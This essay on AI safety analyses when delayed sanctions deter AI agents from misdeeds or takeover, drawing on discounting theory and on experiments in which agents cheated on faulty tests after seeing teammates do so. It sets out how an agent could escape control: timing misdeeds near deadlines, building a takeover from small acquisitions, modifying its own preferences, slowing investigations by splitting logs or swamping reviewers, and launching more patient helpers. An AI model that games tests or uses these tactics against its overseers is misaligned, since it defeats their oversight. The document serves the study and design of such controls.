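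Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labelled as rejected.

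Agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones, but rejection still gave much less protection than near-certain detection might suggest. Vaid suggests that the record supplies a method as well as a sign of approval. An agent that has failed an impossible test with honest code can see code in the record that passes it.

The experiments are weak evidence against sanctions in general, because the agents who saw the label had lost nothing themselves. The automatic check also accepted only code that passed the tests, so correct code that failed them received the same label as a rejected cheat. When honest work and cheating are both rejected, the label gives an agent no reason to prefer honesty. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though the agents saw no examples of cheating.

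Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, although they threatened no loss. After one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. An enforcer who discovers a cheat may therefore prevent more copying by removing it from the shared record and explaining the rule than by marking it and leaving it there.

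Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so it needed no deterrent in these experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test instead.

### The missing test of delay

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* varied the certainty of an audit, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* varied the size of a fine, and Vaid varied what agents knew about the treatment of others. No published experiment appears to have varied only the delay of a threatened sanction and measured how often language-model agents misbehave. The central assumption of both designs, that a language model responds less to a later sanction, therefore remains untested.

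Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give an agent a long task and a tempting shortcut, and tell it that if it takes the shortcut, it will certainly lose a useful tool 1, 10 or 100 steps later. They could then vary the tool's value to the task to find the smallest loss that stops the agent from taking the shortcut. The theories predict very different values for this loss, shown here as multiples of the gain from the shortcut.

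| Agent | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.9 | about 38,000 |
| Hyperbolic, $k$ = 0.1 per step | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| Rolling hard horizon of 20 steps | 1 | 1 | no loss is enough |
| Follows the rule regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent would need enough work left after the longest delay for the tool to still matter. The researchers would need to make the late sanction as believable as the early one, perhaps by letting the agent see earlier sanctions arrive on schedule. Otherwise they might measure doubt about enforcement instead of impatience, as may have happened with the late speeding tickets. They would also need a version with no threat, because a model like Claude Opus 5.5 might refuse the shortcut at every delay, and the results would then show nothing about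 its horizon.

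## Whether the match between sanction and horizon lasts

An agent that starts inside the window may leave it if the sanction takes longer to arrive, a takeover becomes faster, or the agent's own horizon shifts. No published experiment appears to have followed an agent through such changes, so the support for this idea comes from a few proofs and a good deal of argument. In the starting example, a sanction of twice the gain arrives after 10 steps and a takeover worth 1,000 times its cost takes 200, so the window runs from γ = 0.933 to γ = 0.966.

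### The last steps before a deadline

If an agent has a fixed deadline at step 100 and a sanction takes ten steps to arrive, the threat can't deter misdeeds after step 90. An agent that can choose when to misbehave will wait until then, so most of the harm could occur in the last ten steps.

The gap doesn't spread to earlier steps by itself. Game theorists describe a case where such a gap does spread, because two players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, since nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before then brings no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But this happens only when the punishment for cheating is the loss of the other player's future cooperation. A fine that an enforcer charges by rule doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, so an agent that misbehaves at step 90 still pays a fine at step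 100.

Withdrawing a tool is a weaker threat near the end, because the agent has fewer steps left in which to use it. Say a misdeed is worth as much to the agent as five steps' use of the tool, the chance of detection is 50%, and an agent that is caught loses the tool from ten steps after the misdeed. At step 81, the agent risks losing the tool for steps 91 to 100, so its expected loss is five steps' use, which equals the gain. After step 81, the expected loss is smaller than the gain, so the final stretch in which the sanction fails to deter misdeeds grows from 10 steps to 19. The sanction still deters misdeeds before then, and an agent that hopes to misuse the tool near the end has even more to lose from an earlier suspension.

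A final payment is only a partial remedy. A payment at step 100 can depend only on reviews that have finished by then, so it does nothing about misdeeds after step 90. Preventing those would require the agent to stop work at step 90 and spend the last tenth of its life waiting for its payment, without the means to do harm.

The payment also has to be large. A payment worth the gains from ten misdeeds easily deters a single one, since an even chance of losing 10 outweighs a gain of 1. But the agent can lose the payment only once, so ten misdeeds gain it 10 and lose it slightly less than 10 on average, and an agent that misbehaves for long enough comes out ahead. To prevent this, the payment would have to match the gains from misbehaving in all 90 working steps. If the enforcer ends the job at the first detection, a payment of about 11 times the gain from one misdeed is enough, because a spree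 then lasts only about 11 steps on average.

### Which agents keep to their plans

A rolling horizon has no last period, but it raises the question of whether the agent will later do what it now plans to do. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove which patterns of discounting keep an agent to its plans in every environment. Write $W_k(t)$ for the weight that an agent of age $k$ gives to a reward at date $t$. The agent never changes its plans without new information if, and only if,

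$$W_k(t) = \alpha_k\,W_1(t) \quad \text{for every } t \ge k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a positive number that may change with age but not with the date of the reward. As the agent gets older, it can scale all its weights up or down together, but it has to leave their proportions alone.

Exponential discounting meets the condition. So does a fixed deadline, because it weights each reward by its date rather than by how far away it is. Hyperbolic discounting and a rolling horizon do not meet it. For example, an agent with a rolling horizon of ten steps gives no weight to a reward 15 steps away, but gives it full weight six steps later.

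An agent can keep to its plan and still be outside the window. Power discounting, with weights of $t^{-2}$, meets the condition, but the agent's horizon grows as it ages. In the starting example, the agent would find the takeover worthwhile from step 7 but respect the sanction only from step 25, so it would never be in the window. If the takeover took 2,000 steps, the agent would be in the window from step 25 to step 65 and then leave it for good.

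Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent loses little reward through small inconsistencies. The reward it loses by changing its plans, judged by its original weights, is at most the total change in its weights from one step to the next. This bound applies to an exponential agent whose planning stops at a cut-off, a design that combines both kinds of discounting. With γ = 0.95 and a cut-off after 100 steps, the bound is about 0.6% of the most the agent could earn. With a cut-off after 20 steps, it is about 37%. The longer cut-off suits the example well because the agent gives a sanction ten steps away 60% of the weight of an immediate one and gives a takeover 200 steps away no weight. But the theorem limits only the agent's own loss, and a change of plan that loses the agent almost no reward could still do great harm to other people.

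An agent can also foresee its own changes of plan. Lattimore and Hutter treat its later selves as players in a game, each choosing one action, and work backwards from the end. In their example of a reward that grows with waiting, an agent that looks two steps ahead no longer waits forever. It has two stable policies, one that collects at odd-numbered steps and one at even-numbered steps. Both follow from the same preferences, so a designer who knew the agent's horizon exactly still couldn't predict which policy it would follow.

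### Takeovers built from short stages

A takeover can be a series of small investments, each worthwhile within the agent's planning horizon. Suppose an agent looks 12 steps ahead and can spend 1 on extra computing power that returns 0.2 a step, starting five steps later. Eight of those returns fall within its horizon and total 1.6, so it goes ahead. If it does this every ten steps, it will have made twenty acquisitions after 200 steps without ever looking more than 12 steps ahead.

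For this agent, the relevant takeover delay is the time each stage takes to produce a net gain. Here that is about ten steps, no longer than the sanction takes to arrive. Any horizon long enough to include the sanction also includes the next stage's net gain, so the window has closed even though the whole takeover still takes 200 steps.

Exponential agents have the same weakness. An agent with γ = 0.95 would value each stage at about three times what it gives up for it. But it could foresee the later stages, so an overseer who could read its plans would find them there. The agent with the rolling horizon has no such plan and could truthfully deny having one.

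How much this argument matters depends on whether real takeovers divide into stages that are each useful for ordinary work. Turner's results on the general usefulness of options make that plausible for computing power, money and access. A quick sanction can deter a stage that breaks a rule. Legitimate purchases are harder to deter because no single one is a misdeed. A limit on total holdings would stop them, whatever the agent's planning horizon.

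### Agents that change themselves

An exponential discounter has no reason of its own to become more patient. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 will have to choose between a reward of 10 at step 20 and a reward of 12 at step 25. Today it values the 10 at 3.6 and the 12 at 3.3. If it raised its γ to 0.99, its later self would choose the 12, which today's agent considers worse. The proof about consistent plans generalises this. The agent's current and future discount weights already agree, so changing the future ones can only lead to choices that today's agent ranks as equal or worse.

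There is an exception when other agents are watching. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's point that an AI system vulnerable to blackmail might gain by visibly changing itself to dislike giving in, because blackmailers would then leave it alone. A sanction is also a threat, so an agent could gain in the same way by making itself indifferent to fines, provided enforcers gave up on agents they couldn't deter. Enforcers can remove this motive by restricting such agents instead.

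Miller and Yampolskiy's main argument concerns agents whose plans are inconsistent. Such an agent expects its later selves to make choices that it now objects to, so it has a reason to change them. It could rewrite its preferences so that $m$ steps after the change, a reward $t$ steps ahead has the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+t+m}$$

The later self then ranks dates exactly as the earlier one did. Miller and Yampolskiy don't discuss the effect on the agent's patience, but the formula implies that patience grows without limit. A reward ten steps away has 9% of the weight of an immediate one at the moment of the change, and 91% a hundred steps later.

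No window for a hyperbolic agent lasts once the agent makes this repair. Suppose a sanction takes ten steps and a takeover takes 20,000. An agent with $k = 0.1$ respects the sanction and declines the takeover, whose discounted value is half what would make it worthwhile. If the agent makes the same repair, it will find the takeover worthwhile 11 steps later.

The repair has the opposite effect on an agent with a rolling horizon. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead would commit to caring only about those particular 20 steps. This would in effect give it a deadline, and a sanction delayed by ten steps would stop deterring it halfway to that deadline.

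The agent might also bind its later selves without changing what they want. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could reduce their intelligence and resources, or distort their information, so that they follow its instructions for fear of making worse decisions. A later self that knew less might also fail to foresee a sanction.

They give several reasons why an AI system might leave its preferences alone. Its creators may have prevented the change, or it may dislike changing itself. It may also wait until it is free of human control, to avoid revealing that it can depart from its programmers' purposes. These arguments concern ideal reasoners. Present language models may not have preferences stable enough to defend, since their measured patience shifts with the wording of a question. But because an agent might be waiting, its not modifying itself under supervision is weak evidence that it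 doesn't want to.

### Pushing detection past the horizon

A short-sighted agent can get around the sanction more simply by slowing the investigation, since it only has to postpone detection, not avoid it. In the example, the sanction deters an agent with γ = 0.95 if it arrives within 13 steps but not if it takes 14. Even at the top of the window, it fails if it takes more than 20 steps.

The next table shows the most each of three agents could spend on postponing detection and still profit from the misdeed, as a multiple of the gain. The last column shows how much heavier the sanction would have to be to offset the longer delay.

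| Agent | 10 extra steps | 100 extra steps | Increase that cancels 100 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.933 | 0.50 | 1.00 | about 1,000-fold |
| γ = 0.966 | nothing | 0.96 | 32-fold |
| Hard horizon of 15 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | none is enough |

The agent will also accept a later loss that a more patient agent would avoid. If hiding a misdeed leads to a loss of five times the gain after 50 steps, an agent with γ = 0.933 counts that loss as only 0.16 of the gain. So a short horizon, which is meant to prevent elaborate schemes, encourages easy, clumsy concealment that the agent doesn't expect to last. For example, the agent might split the record of an action across several logs, or overwhelm its reviewers with requests for clarification.

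An agent also discounts a heavier penalty for concealment, so an enforcer does better to penalize delay immediately. For example, an agent's permissions could lapse every ten steps unless a review renews them, so an agent that holds up the review prolongs its own suspension. The drawback is that honest agents also lose their permissions whenever reviewers fall behind.

These figures follow from discounting alone. No one has tested whether language models would delay an investigation for this reason, but the experiment proposed earlier could do so by including an option to pay for a later sanction.

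### Faster agents and slower reviews

Human review time is measured in days, but the delays that define the window are measured in the agent's own steps. If an agent becomes twice as fast and its reviewers don't, a sanction that used to arrive after 10 steps arrives after 20. How the takeover delay changes depends on how much of the takeover is the agent's own work and how much is waiting for things outside its control, such as deliveries or people's replies.

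| Agent's speed | Sanction delay | Takeover delay, all own work | Window | Takeover delay, half waiting | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 200 | 0.933 to 0.966 | 200 | 0.933 to 0.966 |
| 2 times | 20 | 200 | barely open | 300 | 0.966 to 0.977 |
| 10 times | 100 | 200 | closed | 1,100 | 0.9931 to 0.9937 |

The window remains open after one doubling of speed if the takeover is all the agent's own work. When half of the takeover is waiting, the ratio of the delays never quite falls to the level at which the window closes. But the window moves, so an agent left at γ = 0.95 is outside it after one doubling because it gives the sanction too little weight.

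Reviews can also slow down even if each agent runs at the same speed as before. If reviewers can handle 100 cases a day and 110 arrive, the wait grows by a day every ten days and reaches ten days after 100 days. This will happen to a developer that adds agents faster than it adds reviewers.

The best evidence on how quickly agents are changing comes from the evaluation organisation METR, though it measures something slightly different from a planning horizon. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Taking fewer actions per task would reduce the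 number of steps in a takeover.

A January update by METR (2026) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 131 days for models since 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a rise in time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart, though the second figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

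Suppose, pessimistically, that the takeover delay halves whenever the time horizon doubles, while the sanction delay stays the same. If the trend continues, the window would close in about 131 days starting from a ratio of 20. Even starting from a ratio of 1,000, it would last only about 2.4 years.

Neither is certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size would shift the closing date by about five months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raises a larger doubt. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times the task length OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times the length Google measured. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal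 figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the benchmark predicted.

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and a takeover would presumably be messier than either. Naam's figures are therefore more relevant to the takeover delay, and they suggest that it is shrinking more slowly than the benchmark trend implies. But a developer can't count on this, because METR considers even its benchmark measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

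### Why developers want longer horizons

Developers may extend an agent's horizon beyond the window because agents with longer horizons sell better. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) points out that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. No fixed limit will therefore satisfy every customer, although this doesn't show how valuable the tasks beyond the limit are.

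Some computer scientists have argued that little useful work needs long-term goals. One reply is that a company that decides to build only short-horizon systems may just be building the longest-horizon systems it currently can, as a company interested only in profit would. If the achievable horizon keeps growing, the decision provides no protection. Even if long-horizon training were worth only as much as 50% more computing power, almost everyone might still adopt it.

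The computer scientists answered that training gets harder as the horizon grows, because the learning signal weakens and suitable data becomes scarcer. Returns may therefore diminish quickly while costs rise, and the most economical horizon could for a long time remain far shorter than a takeover requires.

Diminishing returns do create such a point, but they don't hold it in place. Suppose every doubling of the horizon $h$ adds the same amount to a system's value, while the cost of training grows in proportion to $h$. The developer's profit is

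$$a\ln h - b\,h$$

which is highest at $h = a/b$. If the cost $b$ halves, the best horizon doubles. The answer therefore needs costs to stay high as well as returns to diminish, and training methods have been getting cheaper and better.

Tasks have grown longer since then, which is evidence against the answer because it shows that developers have found ways to profit from longer tasks than the argument might have led people to expect. The evidence is not decisive, though. Task length is a poor guide to how far ahead an agent cares, and tasks of a few days are still short compared with a takeover that needs months.

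The reply also suggests a better research goal than staying behind the frontier. Researchers could pick a long-horizon task and try to solve it using only systems trained over a shorter horizon. In MONA, for example, a far-sighted overseer guides an agent that optimises only for the present. Each success would reduce what a developer gives up by keeping horizons short.

### Handing work to another agent

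An agent can stay inside the window while employing agents that are outside it. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.94 can finish its job sooner by launching a helper with γ = 0.99. The helper values the takeover at 134 times what it must give up to pursue it, so it has strong reason to start preparing. The first agent doesn't want a takeover, but it has no reason to prevent one. Even a guaranteed sanction 100,000 times as large as the first agent's gain from launching the helper wouldn't deter it if the sanction came only when the takeover succeeded, 200 steps later.

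In a group of agents that can delegate work to one another, the least patient agent must be patient enough for the sanction to deter it, and the most patient must be too impatient to attempt a takeover. A single long-horizon agent can therefore put the whole group outside the window between these limits.

People can produce the same effect by connecting a short-horizon agent to a program that stores its goals and returns them each day. The combined system can then pursue a long plan even if no part of it has a long horizon. The best moment to intervene is when one agent launches another, because a sanction for launching an unapproved helper can follow immediately.

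### What a designer could monitor and correct

The sanction delay is the easiest to monitor. Besides checking their logs, enforcers can plant known misdeeds in the work under review and time how long reviewers take to find them. In the example, the limit is 20 steps for the most patient agent in the window. If the delay approaches a particular agent's limit, the developer can slow that agent down until the reviewers catch up. This reduces output, but it works at once and needs no retraining.

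The developer can see a deadline gap in advance and schedule harmless work for it. They can also count launches of other agents and total holdings of computing power or money, as long as the agent can't obtain these through channels that nobody records.

The agent's patience is harder to track. After every update, developers could repeat a test that involves delayed losses and retrain the agent if its answers had changed. That would catch accidental drift and the effects of a new training method. It might miss an agent that recognised the test, or one that was waiting for less supervision before it changed itself.

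Nobody can observe the takeover delay directly. Developers can have teams attempt the early stages of a takeover in a closed environment and time them, but the result applies only to the routes the teams think of. The sensible correction is to keep a wide margin between the two delays and review it whenever a more capable model comes into use.

A single developer can do least about commercial pressure. It can keep its own agents' horizons short, but customers with longer tasks can go to a competitor. A common limit would require a law or an agreement among developers, and outsiders would need some way to check the horizon over which a company trains its models.
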